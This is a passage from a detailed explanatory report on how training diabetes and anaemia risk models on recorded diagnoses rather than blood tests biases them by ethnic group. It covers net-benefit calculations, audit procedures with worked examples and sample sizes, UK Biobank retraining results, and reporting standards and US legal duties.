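Estimates for Black and Hispanic adults are harder to make because the paper does not show how many of them are just above the threshold. Coots and colleagues found that leaving out race changed the recommendation for only 3% of Black adults and 4% of Hispanic adults. If these groups lose about as many tests because of the label as Asian and White adults do, the choice of label could matter as much to them as whether the model includes race.

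All of this assumes that a clinic tests everyone who scores above 1.5%, or about 85% of adults. Existing guidance recommends nearly the same. *Clinical performance and health equity implications*, an analysis of the American Diabetes Association's 2023 criteria, found that 83.1% of US adults without diagnosed diabetes, or 179 million people, were eligible for screening. The telephone survey described earlier suggests that far fewer get tested. A score with a 1.5% threshold would therefore add little to the guidelines themselves, and its effect would depend on whether doctors acted on it.

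### What a borderline test is worth

A person just above the threshold gains little from a test, almost by definition. Coots and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They set the cost of a test at 1 unit, including the time a patient takes off work, and the benefit of detecting a case at *r* units. For a person with risk *p*, the expected net benefit is

r × p − 1

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/*r*. They chose *r* = 70, which gives a threshold of about 1.4%. To make the results easier to read, they assumed a test costs $100 in all.

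They used the formula to find out how much patients would gain if a model included race. The gains were small.

| Group | Same recommendation with and without race | Average gain per person from including race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

(The 16% of Asian adults whose recommendation changes is slightly more than the 14% in the earlier paper. Both analyses used the same surveys, so the gap gives some idea of how much such figures depend on the details of a model.)

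Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for label bias, but a rough version is easy to do. Asian adults who lose a test because of the label have a true risk between 1.5% and 1.92%, so each misses a net benefit of $5 to $34. This affects 3% of Asian adults, so the average loss across all Asian adults is about 60 cents per person. For White adults it is about 50 cents. By this measure, label bias at a 1.5% threshold does very little harm.

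*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025), the published successor to the 2023 paper, makes the same general argument using heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer instead of diabetes. It found that 95% or more of people would get the same recommendation whether or not the model included race. For heart disease, including race added 2 units of net benefit per 10,000 people to a baseline of 388, where one unit is the benefit of treating one person who needs it. The diabetes example reappears in a review by Coots, Linn and colleagues, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. The results were similar, with 94% of people getting the same recommendation and the inclusion of race improving the total benefit of screening by 0.2%.

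None of these papers shows that the choice of label is harmless. The review used a diabetes label that combined diagnoses with blood tests, and it warns that a label based on diagnoses alone could understate risk in groups with less access to care. The 2025 paper assumes that the models that include race estimate risk accurately. Coots and colleagues caution that their results might not apply where a gap between groups comes from how doctors diagnose a disease, and that including race could then worsen the bias.

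The reassurance also depends on having enough tests. Coots and colleagues considered a budget that covered only the riskiest half of Americans, which would raise the diabetes threshold to about 6%. Including race would then help minority patients roughly ten times as much as before. Label errors would also do more harm. An Asian patient with a true risk of 6.5% who is not tested loses a net benefit of about $355, about ten times the largest individual loss in the earlier calculation. The loss to the population as a whole is smaller because someone else gets the test, but the label error still moves that test from one group to another.

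There is some evidence that the effect can be large when tests are scarce. When Jeong and colleagues simulated testing only the highest-scoring 10% of a British cohort, a model trained on records found 32% of the undiagnosed diabetes in non-White participants, compared with 89% for a model trained on blood tests.

### Counting people who already have a diagnosis

The survey comparison also counts people who already have a diagnosis and so don't need a screening test. About five in every 10,000 Asian adults have diabetes and would lose the offer of a test under the diagnosis-trained model, but doctors would already have diagnosed about four of them. Among White adults, about six in every 10,000 would lose the offer despite having diabetes, and about five of them would already have a diagnosis. The model would therefore miss roughly one undiagnosed case per 10,000 adults in either group.

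That figure could be too low, because people near the threshold are mostly young. If their recording rate were 61%, as it is in adults under 40, about 800 of the 10,000 Asian adults would no longer be offered a test. Perhaps four to six of those 800 would have undiagnosed diabetes.

Leaving out people who already have a diagnosis also weakens the argument that borderline patients have little to lose. If doctors have diagnosed 87% of cases among White adults with a true risk of exactly 1.5%, such an adult has about a 0.2% chance of undiagnosed diabetes, which is the only reason to test. An Asian adult who just misses the cut-off on a diagnosis-trained model has a true risk of 1.92% and, with 78% of cases diagnosed, a 0.42% chance of undiagnosed diabetes, about twice as high. If the test is just worth its cost for the White adult, it is worth about twice its cost for the Asian adult.

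Repeating the rough calculation on this basis raises the average loss per Asian adult from about 60 cents to nearly $3 and lowers the average loss per White adult to about 30 cents. The amounts are still small, and they depend on HbA1c recording rates that may not hold for people at such low risk. But the loss for Asian adults is now about ten times that for White adults, whereas the two groups looked almost equally affected when the calculation also included diagnosed cases.

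## Auditing a model against measured outcomes

An auditor usually has one finished model, often built by someone else, and can't retrain it on a better label. But the auditor can compare the model's scores with blood test results from people whose data weren't used to develop it. Doing this separately for each group shows whether the model understates risk more for some groups than for others.

### The procedure

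1. State the decision that the score serves. Write down who would get a blood test because of it, at what threshold or within what number of tests, and which result counts as diabetes. An error at a score of 20% hardly matters if the clinic tests everyone above 1.5%.
2. Find a sample in which everyone had a blood test, whether or not a doctor wanted one. In the US this usually means NHANES. Its questions may not match the model's inputs exactly. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, ran three established models on NHANES data. Two of them used diabetes in a parent as an input, and the researchers had to substitute diabetes in any close relative. A model that reads chest X-rays cannot run on this survey at all.
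3. Choose the people. To check a score that is meant to estimate total diabetes, keep everyone. To check how well a screening programme would find new cases, keep only people without a diagnosis.
4. Apply the survey weights, which show how many US adults each participant represents. NHANES has separate weights for the interview, the examination and the fasting tests, so the choice depends on the blood test. CDC's *Appendix B*, which describes the methods behind its national estimates, combines people with a diagnosis from the full interview sample with undiagnosed people from the smaller fasting sample.
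5. Score everyone exactly as the clinic would, without refitting the model.
6. Compare the groups on the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration curve near the threshold, and the share of undiagnosed cases that the model would send for testing. Give each figure a 95% confidence interval that allows for the weights and for the survey's habit of recruiting people in local clusters.

Let *w* be a person's weight, *s* their score and *t* the threshold, and let *y* be 1 if they have diabetes by the chosen standard and 0 if not. Then

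observed-to-expected ratio = Σ(w × y) / Σ(w × s)

share of undiagnosed cases sent for testing = Σ(w × y, where s ≥ t) / Σ(w × y)

For the share sent for testing, both sums cover only people without a diagnosis.

The calibration curve plots the observed rate of diabetes against the score. Near a threshold of 5%, an auditor can take everyone who scores between 4% and 6% and calculate what percentage have diabetes. This check is necessary because the observed-to-expected ratio averages over all scores, so it can equal 1 even when the model understates risk near the threshold and overstates it elsewhere.

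The auditor should also decide before looking at the results how large an error counts as a failure.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Groups A and B each contain 10,000 adults. In each group, 6,000 people have a true diabetes risk of 2%, 3,000 have a risk of 6% and 1,000 have a risk of 20%, so 500 people in each group have diabetes. At every level of risk, doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in A and 70% of those in B.

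A model that fits these diagnoses perfectly gives people in A scores of 1.8%, 5.4% and 18%, and people in B scores of 1.4%, 4.2% and 14%. The clinic doesn't have enough tests for most adults, so it offers one to anyone who scores at least 5%.

| Invented audit | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model predicts | 450 | 350 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 450 | 350 |
| Diabetes by diagnosis or blood test | 500 | 500 |
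| Observed-to-expected ratio, against diagnoses | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) | 1.00 (0.90–1.11) |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, against diagnoses and blood tests | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) | 1.43 (1.31–1.56) |
| Undiagnosed cases | 50 | 150 |
| Undiagnosed cases sent for a test | 38, or 76% (63–86%) | 60, or 40% (33–48%) |

The model's predicted risk exactly matches the rate of diagnosed diabetes in both groups, but it is 10% below the rate found by blood tests in group A and 30% below it in group B. If the auditor had set 1.25 as the highest acceptable ratio of measured to predicted risk, the model would pass in A and fail in B.

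The problem arises among the 3,000 people in each group whose true risk is 6%, because those in A score 5.4% and get a test, while those in B score 4.2% and don't. As a result, the clinic leaves 12 undiagnosed cases untested in A and 90 in B.

If an auditor calculates the observed-to-expected ratio only for people without a diagnosis, the model seems to overstate risk in both groups. In group A, these people's scores add up to about 407 expected cases, but only 50 have diabetes, a ratio of 0.12. In group B, 150 have diabetes against 324 expected, a ratio of 0.46. This happens because the model predicts whether a person has a diagnosis, and the auditor has excluded everyone who does.

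The ratio is still useful for comparing the groups. It is almost four times as high in group B, so a given score goes with much more undiagnosed diabetes there. But for a model trained on diagnoses, the ratio is easier to interpret when it is calculated for the whole sample.

### How many cases an audit needs

An audit's precision depends mostly on the number of cases, which can be small even in a survey of thousands of people. With *n* cases, the 95% interval for an observed-to-expected ratio runs roughly from the ratio times e^(−1.96/√n) to the ratio times e^(1.96/√n).

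The 2011–2016 survey, which used all three blood tests, found 69 Black and 53 Asian participants with undiagnosed diabetes. The table gives the interval around a ratio of 1.0 for a model that predicts undiagnosed diabetes. It also gives the survey's margin of error for the prevalence of undiagnosed diabetes, accounting for weights and clustering.

| Group | Undiagnosed cases | Interval around a ratio of 1.0, from the count alone | Survey's margin of error |
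|---|---|---|---|
| White | 138 | 0.85–1.18 | ±21% |
| Hispanic | 110 | 0.83–1.21 | ±23% |
| Black | 69 | 0.79–1.27 | ±26% |
| Asian | 53 | 0.76–1.31 | ±36% |

Suppose that an audit found a ratio of 1.25 for Asian adults, meaning that the model understated their risk by a fifth. From the count alone, the interval would run from 0.95 to 1.64, so the auditor could not rule out an accurate model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio *R*, an auditor needs about

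n = (2.8 / ln R)²

cases. For a ratio of 1.25 that is 157 cases, and closer to 280 once the calculation allows for the wider margin in the Asian sample.

Comparing two groups is even harder. With 53 Asian and 138 White cases, one group's ratio would have to be about 37% higher than the other's for the difference to be statistically significant, even before allowing for clustering. The recording rates for all three tests imply that, among undiagnosed adults who score 10%, Asian adults are about 31% more likely than White adults to have diabetes. The survey is too small to confirm a gap of that size.

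An audit that uses HbA1c alone has a better chance of detecting the gap between Asian and White adults, because the survey measured HbA1c in 16,189 people but two-hour glucose in only 5,315, and the expected gap is larger when measured by HbA1c. However, HbA1c alone misses many cases of diabetes.

The share of cases sent for testing is just as uncertain. If a model flagged 21 of the 53 Asian participants with undiagnosed diabetes, the share would be 40%, with an interval from 28% to 53%. Even if it flagged all 53 at a threshold of 1.5%, it could still miss up to about 6% of such cases in the population.

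Newer survey data is still imprecise. CDC estimates that 5.4% of Asian adults had undiagnosed diabetes in 2017–2020, with an interval from 3.5% to 8.3%. Auditors can pool several rounds of the survey to narrow the interval, but the result then averages over years in which doctors' testing habits may have changed.

In *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising prediction models, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing imprecision with bias. Imprecision means wide intervals from a small sample, while bias is a systematic error in the estimate. An audit that finds no significant difference among 53 cases has not shown that the model is fair, because it may have had too few cases to detect a difference.

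Broad categories can hide errors that cancel out. In the 2011–2016 survey, 27.0% of Asian adults had diabetes after adjustment for age, sex and BMI, but the figure was 21.3% for East Asian adults, 27.7% for South Asian adults and 33.4% for Southeast Asian adults. A model that predicted a 27% risk for every group would have a ratio of observed to predicted diabetes of 1.00 for Asian adults as a whole, 0.79 for East Asian adults and 1.24 for Southeast Asian adults. The intervals for the East and Southeast Asian figures (15.7–26.9% and 25.7–41.1%) only just overlap, so the difference is probably real.

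An audit of undiagnosed cases could hardly check this, because the survey found only 19 among East Asian, 12 among South Asian and 11 among Southeast Asian participants. With 11 cases, the interval around a ratio of 1.0 runs from 0.55 to 1.81. The subgroup data are also in restricted files, which researchers can use only through a government data centre. The public files of the National Health Interview Survey, the household survey that CDC uses for diagnosed diabetes, have also lacked Hispanic and Asian subgroups since 2019.

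### Good ranking with poor calibration

A model's AUC depends only on the order of its scores, so it cannot show that a group's scores are all too low. Yet researchers often conclude from similar AUCs across groups that a model works equally well for everyone. In the invented audit, the AUC is 0.73 in both groups, whether the auditor uses diagnoses or blood tests, but the model sends 76% of undiagnosed cases for testing in one group and 40% in the other.

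The chest X-ray model from Chicago shows the same thing in real patients. Lagari and colleagues found that it ranked patients by risk most accurately among Asian patients (AUC 0.87, compared with 0.83 for White patients), but its calibration was worst for them. They measured calibration with the calibration slope, which compares how steeply observed and predicted risk rise from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring patients. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher slope means that the model understates risk for high-scoring patients. The slope was 1.26 for Asian patients (interval 1.10 to 1.44), 1.08 for Latino patients and 0.94 for Black patients. For White patients it did not differ significantly from 1.

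These slopes reflect only the diabetes in patients' records. If doctors missed a larger share of cases in Asian patients, as the national surveys suggest, the model understates their risk by more than the slope indicates.

### A yardstick made of diagnoses

Cronjé and colleagues carried out one of the few published audits of diabetes models by race, and it shows how an audit can end up using diagnoses as its standard. They scored 9,987 NHANES participants from 1999 to 2010 who had no diabetes diagnosis, 8,674 of them White and 1,313 Black. NHANES does not follow people over time, so the researchers could not see who later developed diabetes. Instead, they compared the average predicted risk for each race with national rates of newly diagnosed cases from the US Diabetes Surveillance System.

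The Framingham Offspring Risk Score, developed on a population that was 99% White, wrongly ranked White people as being at higher risk than Black people. For participants in the 1999–2000 survey, it predicted that 7% of White people and 6% of Black people would develop diabetes within eight years. The national figures were 5% and 8%, which gives observed-to-expected ratios of about 0.7 and 1.3. The ARIC model, the only one that uses race as an input, overstated risk for both groups. Cronjé and colleagues report that its ratio of predicted to observed risk averaged 2.31 for White participants and 1.22 for Black participants, equivalent to observed-to-expected ratios of about 0.43 and 0.82.

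The third model was the Prediabetes Risk Test, a short questionnaire widely used in the US. Its predicted-to-observed ratios were 9.51 for White and 5.05 for Black participants, but these ratios are weak evidence about calibration. The test gives points rather than probabilities, and it flags people who may have prediabetes as well as diabetes. The researchers compared the share of people it flagged, about half of all adults, with the share who developed diabetes over eight years.

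The national rates almost certainly count only diagnosed diabetes. CDC calculates the number of new cases by race from the National Health Interview Survey, in which interviewers ask adults whether a health professional has told them they have diabetes and, if so, at what age. CDC counts as new cases everyone who reports a diagnosis at their current age and half of those who report one at an age a year younger. It used this method, which involves no blood test, for every year from 2000 to 2021.

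Cronjé and colleagues acknowledge that uneven detection could exaggerate or reduce the gap they found, but they are less concerned about this because national data show no observable difference in detection. That is too confident, because the difference in recording rates between Black and White adults reverses depending on whether HbA1c or fasting glucose is used.

Dividing the observed rates by the recording rates from 2011–2016 gives a rough correction. It raises the ARIC model's ratio for Black participants from 0.82 to 0.99 by HbA1c, or to 1.09 by all three tests. For White participants, the ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.50 or 0.64. This probably corrects too much, because many of the cases doctors missed at first would have been diagnosed within the eight or nine years. Still, the model's apparent overstatement of risk for Black people may be partly or wholly due to measuring outcomes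 by doctors' diagnoses. Its developers counted cases found by blood test, so it should predict more diabetes than doctors diagnose.

The difference between the groups remains after the correction. Uneven recording could explain it only if the share of cases that doctors diagnosed was little more than half as large among White people as among Black people, and there is no blood test evidence of a gap near that size.

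Age may be a bigger problem. The Black participants were about five or six years younger than the White participants, which lowers their predicted risk. Cronjé and colleagues appear to have compared these predictions with age-adjusted national rates, which remove the effect of age from the observed rates but not from the predictions. That mismatch could explain some of the understated risk for Black participants.

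Following the same people until a doctor diagnoses them would fix the mismatch in age but not the reliance on diagnoses, as the British cohort in the next section shows.

### Auditing without testing everyone

Many models use inputs that no national survey records, so a clinic has to audit them on its own patients, which it can do by testing a random sample. The sample must include patients whose scores would not lead to a test, because testing only high scorers cannot show how many cases the model misses.

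Suppose a clinic tests one in five of the patients who score just below the threshold and one in 50 of those who score much lower. Each case it finds just below the threshold counts as five, and each case further down counts as 50. Doctors' choices about whom to test don't affect the resulting estimates, but the estimates can be very imprecise. If 1% of the people below the threshold have undiagnosed diabetes, 1,000 tests will find about ten cases, and the confidence interval around that count is roughly 5 to 18. The clinic would need that many tests in every group it wanted to compare.

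The method also assumes that people who accept the test resemble those who decline it. People who avoid doctors may well decline, and they are the most likely to have undiagnosed diabetes. If refusals are more common in one group, the audit will understate the model's error for that group. The clinic should at least report how many people in each group declined and how their scores compared with those of people who accepted.

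An audit cannot rely on the HbA1c results already on file. Lagari and colleagues say they could not correct for underdiagnosis because their hospital did not test patients at random.

A clinic that can't test anybody new can look for signs of late diagnosis. If doctors find diabetes later in one group, its members should have higher blood sugar, or more damage to their eyes and kidneys, on the day of diagnosis. The comparison needs only existing records, but it depends on strong assumptions:

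- The disease has to progress at the same speed in each group, or faster progression will look like delay.
- The measure has to mean the same thing in each group. HbA1c may fail here, because it runs higher in Black than in White Americans at the same glucose level. Eye damage avoids that problem, but only if doctors examine everyone's eyes equally often.
- The mix of mild and severe disease has to be similar. A group with more severe disease will have higher average readings at diagnosis even if doctors test everyone at the same stage.

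The comparison also omits people who are never diagnosed. A large gap in severity at diagnosis is therefore a good reason to blood-test a random sample of people, but auditors cannot calculate a recording rate or an observed-to-expected ratio from the gap itself.

### Reporting standards and legal duties

Journals and reviewers could already expose a weak label with the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or evaluate a prediction model. Under item 8a of the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), authors should define the outcome, explain why they chose it, state "whether the method of outcome assessment is consistent across sociodemographic groups", and report any discrepancies. Other items cover known health inequalities, the reasoning behind the sample size, and calibration plots.

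This standard requires disclosure. Developers who trained a model on diagnosis codes could comply by saying so and noting that doctors test some groups less often, without measuring how the difference in testing affects the model's scores.

PROBAST+AI is for people who judge a finished study. It has 16 questions on how developers built a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Two of the questions about outcomes bear directly on diagnosis labels:

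- "Were outcomes defined and assessed in a similar way for all participants?" The Chicago study applied one definition to everyone, but only some patients had an HbA1c test, so a careful assessor should probably answer no.
- "Were outcome assessments made without use or knowledge of predictor data?" A doctor who orders a test because a patient is heavy is using one of the model's own inputs to decide whose diabetes gets recorded.

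Moons and colleagues let the assessor decide whether a "no" warrants a rating of high risk. Assessors also rate applicability, which includes whether the outcome matches the intended use. A model that predicts diagnoses is a poor match for a programme that looks for undiagnosed diabetes, even if its developers defined the codes carefully. Neither tool's questions about outcomes require assessors to report the recording rate in each group, which is the number an auditor most needs.

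Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, recommend that organisations regularly compare predictions with actual outcomes by demographic group and make somebody explicitly responsible for monitoring. They also note that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and scarce resources. Such an audit would therefore need measured outcomes to detect label bias.

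US law goes somewhat further than requiring disclosure. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In a 2024 rule, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include risk models. The rule gave organisations such as hospitals and clinics until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Almost every diabetes model uses age, so the rule would apply to nearly all of them. But an organisation could review every input without learning which label the developer used to train the model.

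KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a later HHS final rule that removes disparate impact as a test of discrimination under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. A policy has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The harm from label bias is usually unintended, since developers rarely choose diagnosis codes to disadvantage anyone.

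Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may also weaken enforcement of the rule on decision tools. A US clinic should check the rule's current text with a lawyer before relying on the 2024 version.

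## Retraining on blood tests: what a British cohort showed

An audit can show that a model trained on diagnoses understates risk, but not how many more cases a clinic would find with a better label. To measure that, researchers have to train several models on the same inputs but different labels, then count the cases each one finds. Jeong and colleagues did this in November 2026 with 186,449 UK Biobank participants. These participants have HbA1c results that don't depend on a doctor's decision to test. They also have general practice records from before they enrolled, which NHANES lacks.

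### What the records had missed

HbA1c was 6.5% or more in 6,663 participants. For 1,245 of them, or 19%, nothing on file pointed to diabetes: no diagnosis code, no diabetes drug, and no report by the participant of having the disease. (The recording rates of 87–89% that Young and colleagues' data gave for the same cohort are higher because they include diagnosed people whose HbA1c was below 6.5%, often thanks to treatment. Counted that way, the rate here is also 89%.)

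Many of the missed cases were mild. Doctors had no record of diabetes for 29% of people with an HbA1c between 6.5% and 7.0%, compared with 14% of those at about 8% or above. Within five years, an estimated 81% of the 1,245 had received a diagnosis or a diabetes prescription.

The wide spread in recording rates described earlier came from a model that predicted which participants with a high HbA1c already had a diabetes record, with an AUC of 0.88. Testing accounts for a large part of that spread. Among people with a high HbA1c, 98.7% of those whose general practice had tested them in the previous year had a diabetes record, compared with 39.1% of those without a recent test. This gap is partly due to people being tested regularly once they have a diagnosis.

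### Four labels, one set of inputs

The models had 627 inputs, covering demographics, registration details, healthcare use and a long history of medical codes. The main results come from gradient boosting, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each model scored people it had not trained on. Jeong and colleagues then simulated a clinic that tests the highest-scoring 10% of people without a record, or about 16,500 tests.

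| Label | Who is in the training data | What counts as a "yes" | Cases found per 1,000 tests | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Everyone | A diagnosis, self-report or diabetes drug on file | 15.2 | 0.61 |
| Combined | Everyone | Any of these, or a high HbA1c | 18.9 | 0.65 |
| Measured | People without a record | A high HbA1c | 20.5 | 0.68 |
| Later diagnosis | People without a record | A diagnosis or drug within the next five years | 20.8 | 0.68 |

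The model trained on records found roughly 250 of the 1,245 cases, 26% fewer than the roughly 340 found by the model trained on blood tests. Finding one case took 66 tests with the records model, 49 with the blood-test model and 133 with random testing. The difference was larger when only the top 1% were tested, with the records model finding 18 cases per 1,000 tests and the blood-test model finding 34. Logistic regression gave a similar result, with the records model finding 22% fewer cases.

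Switching from the recorded label to the measured one corrects the cases that doctors missed, but it also removes people who already have a diagnosis from the training data. A model trained on the recorded label estimates g, the chance of a recorded diagnosis, while one trained on the measured label estimates u, the chance that a person without a diagnosis has diabetes. The combined label corrects the missed cases and keeps diagnosed people in the data, so a model trained on it estimates p, the risk of diabetes whether diagnosed or not.

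With 10% of people tested, the combined label recovered about 70% of the lost cases. Averaged over programmes that test between 1% and 20% of people, it recovered about 40%. A developer who wants a score for total diabetes risk should probably use the combined label anyway. For finding undiagnosed cases, training on people without a record seems better. (Rescaling the record-trained scores by an estimated recording rate did less well than retraining.)

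None of these models ranks people well, though. By Young and colleagues' figures, testing everyone with a BMI of 30 or more would mean testing 23% of people without a diagnosis and would find 59% of the undiagnosed cases. With the best-labelled model here, finding half the cases would mean testing 26% of people. The two studies define cases slightly differently, but a model with 627 inputs should do better than BMI alone. The model probably does worse because BMI is not among the inputs Jeong and colleagues list. The choice of label might matter more or less in a model that includes BMI.

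### Who gained, and who had to take a test

Among white participants, both models found 18% of the undiagnosed cases. Among non-white participants, the model trained on the recorded label found 32% (about 50 of 157), while the model trained on the measured label found 89% (about 140; 95% interval for the increase: 47 to 64 percentage points). These roughly 90 extra cases account for nearly all of the difference between the two models.

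The retrained model found the extra cases by selecting 74% of non-white participants for a test, up from 26%. About 6,000 non-white participants had no record of diabetes, so this meant about 2,900 more blood tests, or 33 for each extra case. Because the total number of tests was fixed, white participants had about 2,900 fewer, but the model still found nearly as many cases among them as before.

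About 3% of the non-white participants selected by either model had diabetes. The other 97% took a test that found no diabetes, which is a real drawback. But the 3% rate was about twice the 1.6% among white participants selected by the retrained model. Even among the non-white participants the retrained model did not select, about 1.1% had undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 0.7% of all white participants. Judged by who is likely to benefit from testing, the model still selected too few non-white participants.

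However, the model did little to distinguish non-white participants with diabetes from those without it. Testing all of them would have found diabetes in 2.6%, compared with 3.1% of those the model selected. A clinic could get most of the benefit from a simple rule. In *Ethnic differences in prevalence of actionable HbA1c levels in UK Biobank*, Anderson, Welsh and colleagues (2021) suggest that clinics consider offering HbA1c tests to all middle-aged and older South Asian and Black people, without calculating a risk score first. In their data, a clinic would test 28 South Asian or 33 Black participants to find one undiagnosed case of diabetes, but only six or seven to find one person with either diabetes or prediabetes. Counting prediabetes makes testing look much more worthwhile, provided that the people identified get help to avoid diabetes.

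Jeong and colleagues also calculated net benefit for a clinic that tests everyone whose risk of undiagnosed diabetes is above 1%. That threshold implies that finding one case is worth testing 99 people who don't have diabetes. After subtracting one case for every 99 such tests, the net benefit was 1.2 cases per 1,000 people with the measured label and 0.7 with the recorded one.

### How much of this comes from unequal recording

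Among participants with a high HbA1c, 82% of white and 78% of non-white people had a record of diabetes, a gap of about three percentage points before rounding. These rates don't support reading the rise from 32% to 89% as a measure of how badly doctors had overlooked non-white patients.

Undiagnosed diabetes was nearly four times as common among non-white participants as among white participants, mainly because diabetes itself was more common. If doctors had recorded 82% of cases in both groups, the rate of undiagnosed diabetes among non-white participants would have been about 2.2% instead of 2.6%, still three times the white rate. By this calculation, unequal recording explains about a fifth of the gap. The test may explain some of the rest, since HbA1c tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same glucose level.

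A survey designed to represent England's population found a difference in the same direction. The Office for National Statistics bulletin *Risk factors for pre-diabetes and undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in England* (2024) reports that 5% of Black and Asian adults had undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, compared with 2% of adults in other ethnic groups. But among people who had the disease, the undiagnosed share was similar in both groups.

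Higher prevalence can't be the full explanation either, because it should also have led the record-trained model to give non-white people high scores. In Young and colleagues' data from the same cohort, 17% of non-white participants already had a diabetes diagnosis, compared with 7% of white participants. Something else must have outweighed the effect of this difference on the model's scores.

The most likely candidate is the set of inputs that describe a person's medical care. A model trained on records learns to give higher scores to people who have the frequent appointments and tests that follow a diagnosis. Care for one condition also leads to tests for another. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that diabetes raised the odds of a urine test for kidney disease about tenfold. But among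 people without a diagnosis, a recent diabetes test often means that a doctor has already checked for diabetes and found nothing. Only 59 of the 1,245 people with undiagnosed diabetes had been tested for it in the previous year. If a model gives higher scores to people in regular care, many of the tests offered on the basis of those scores will therefore go to people who don't have diabetes.

Jeong and colleagues' results with fewer inputs fit this explanation. The table gives cases found per 1,000 tests.

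| Inputs | Boosting, records | Boosting, blood tests | Logistic regression, records | Logistic regression, blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 627 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| Without the code history (115) | 15.5 | 19.4 | 15.7 | 20.5 |
| Demographic and administrative only (67) | 16.2 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 18.8 |

With only demographic and administrative inputs, the shortfall from training on records fell from 26% to 8% for boosting and from 22% to 6% for logistic regression, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant. The gap narrowed for boosting mostly because the blood-test model got worse, and for logistic regression because the record-trained model improved from 14.3 to 17.6 cases per 1,000 tests. With both methods, the record-trained model did best when it had the fewest inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warned about this effect, and developers who have only diagnoses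 could try using fewer inputs as an easy way to improve their models.

The later-diagnosis label provides more evidence against blaming unequal recording. Like the recorded label, it depends on doctors finding the disease, but the model trained on it found as many cases as the one trained on blood tests. Unlike the recorded label, it leaves people with an existing diagnosis out of the training data and counts cases that doctors found later.

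It is still unclear how much each of these causes contributed for non-white participants, because the study gives no results by ethnicity for the smaller sets of inputs or for the later-diagnosis label. The safest reading is that a modest difference in recording contributed, but training on people already in care contributed more.

### Anaemia, where the gap runs the other way

Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison for anaemia, meaning a haemoglobin level below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. Doctors had missed far more of it, leaving 62% of cases unrecorded. But they had recorded a larger share of cases in non-white participants (57%) than in white participants (36%), and in the most deprived fifth of participants (45%) than in the least deprived (34%).

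Severity doesn't explain this, because among people whose anaemia was missing from the records at enrolment, doctors later recorded it faster in non-white and in deprived participants, even after the researchers adjusted for haemoglobin level. Inherited blood disorders are another possible explanation, because the study counted sickle cell and thalassaemia codes as records of anaemia. Down, Barlow and colleagues (2025), in *Anaemia, ethnicity, and cancer incidence*, found such conditions, including carrier status, recorded for 7.3% of Black, 3.3% of Asian and 0.2% of White patients in English general practice. Yet removing the sickle cell and thalassaemia codes only reduced the ethnic gap in five-year recording from 14 percentage points to 11.

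Doctors may be more alert to anaemia in groups where it is common. Smith, Wright Drakesmith and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and patterns of testing for anaemia in primary care in England*, found that about 30% of Asian, Black and White women had a haemoglobin test in 2019, but the result was low about twice as often in Asian and Black women as in White women. Jeong and colleagues' data can't show whether this difference affects what doctors write down.

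For anaemia, retraining helped different groups. The share of cases found rose from 18% to 28% among white participants and from 12% to 23% among men. Among non-white participants it rose from 55% to 58%, which could be chance, and the retrained model flagged fewer of them for testing (29%, down from 35%). Developers therefore can't assume that training on a measured label will help minority patients in particular. Who benefits depends on the disease and on which patients the old label caused the model to miss.

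### Whether later diagnoses can stand in for a blood test

Few developers have blood tests from everyone, but many can track who is later diagnosed. For diabetes, later diagnoses work reasonably well as a check on case finding. The models trained on blood tests and on later diagnoses ranked people by HbA1c status at enrolment about equally well, with AUCs of 0.680 and 0.677. When the models were tested against diagnoses over the next five years, their AUCs were 0.692 and 0.720, so this test slightly favours the model trained on diagnoses.

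For anaemia, the choice of yardstick reverses the result:

| Anaemia model trained on | AUC against haemoglobin at enrolment | AUC against diagnosis within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Later diagnoses | 0.628 | 0.696 |

Of the four anaemia models, the one trained on later diagnoses ranked first when tested against later diagnoses but last when tested against haemoglobin, so someone who had only medical records would have picked the worst of the four for finding anaemia.

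The difference comes from what doctors do with an abnormal result. Within a year of the first high HbA1c in their general practice records, 81% of the people with previously unrecorded diabetes had a diagnosis or a prescription. For a low haemoglobin, the figure was 38%. Smith and colleagues found that only about half of people with anaemia had another haemoglobin test within a year, although most of those repeat tests were still low. Within five years doctors had recorded 31% of the missed anaemia cases, so later diagnoses mostly show whose anaemia doctors acted on. Doctors may have been right not to record some cases, because mild anaemia often goes away.

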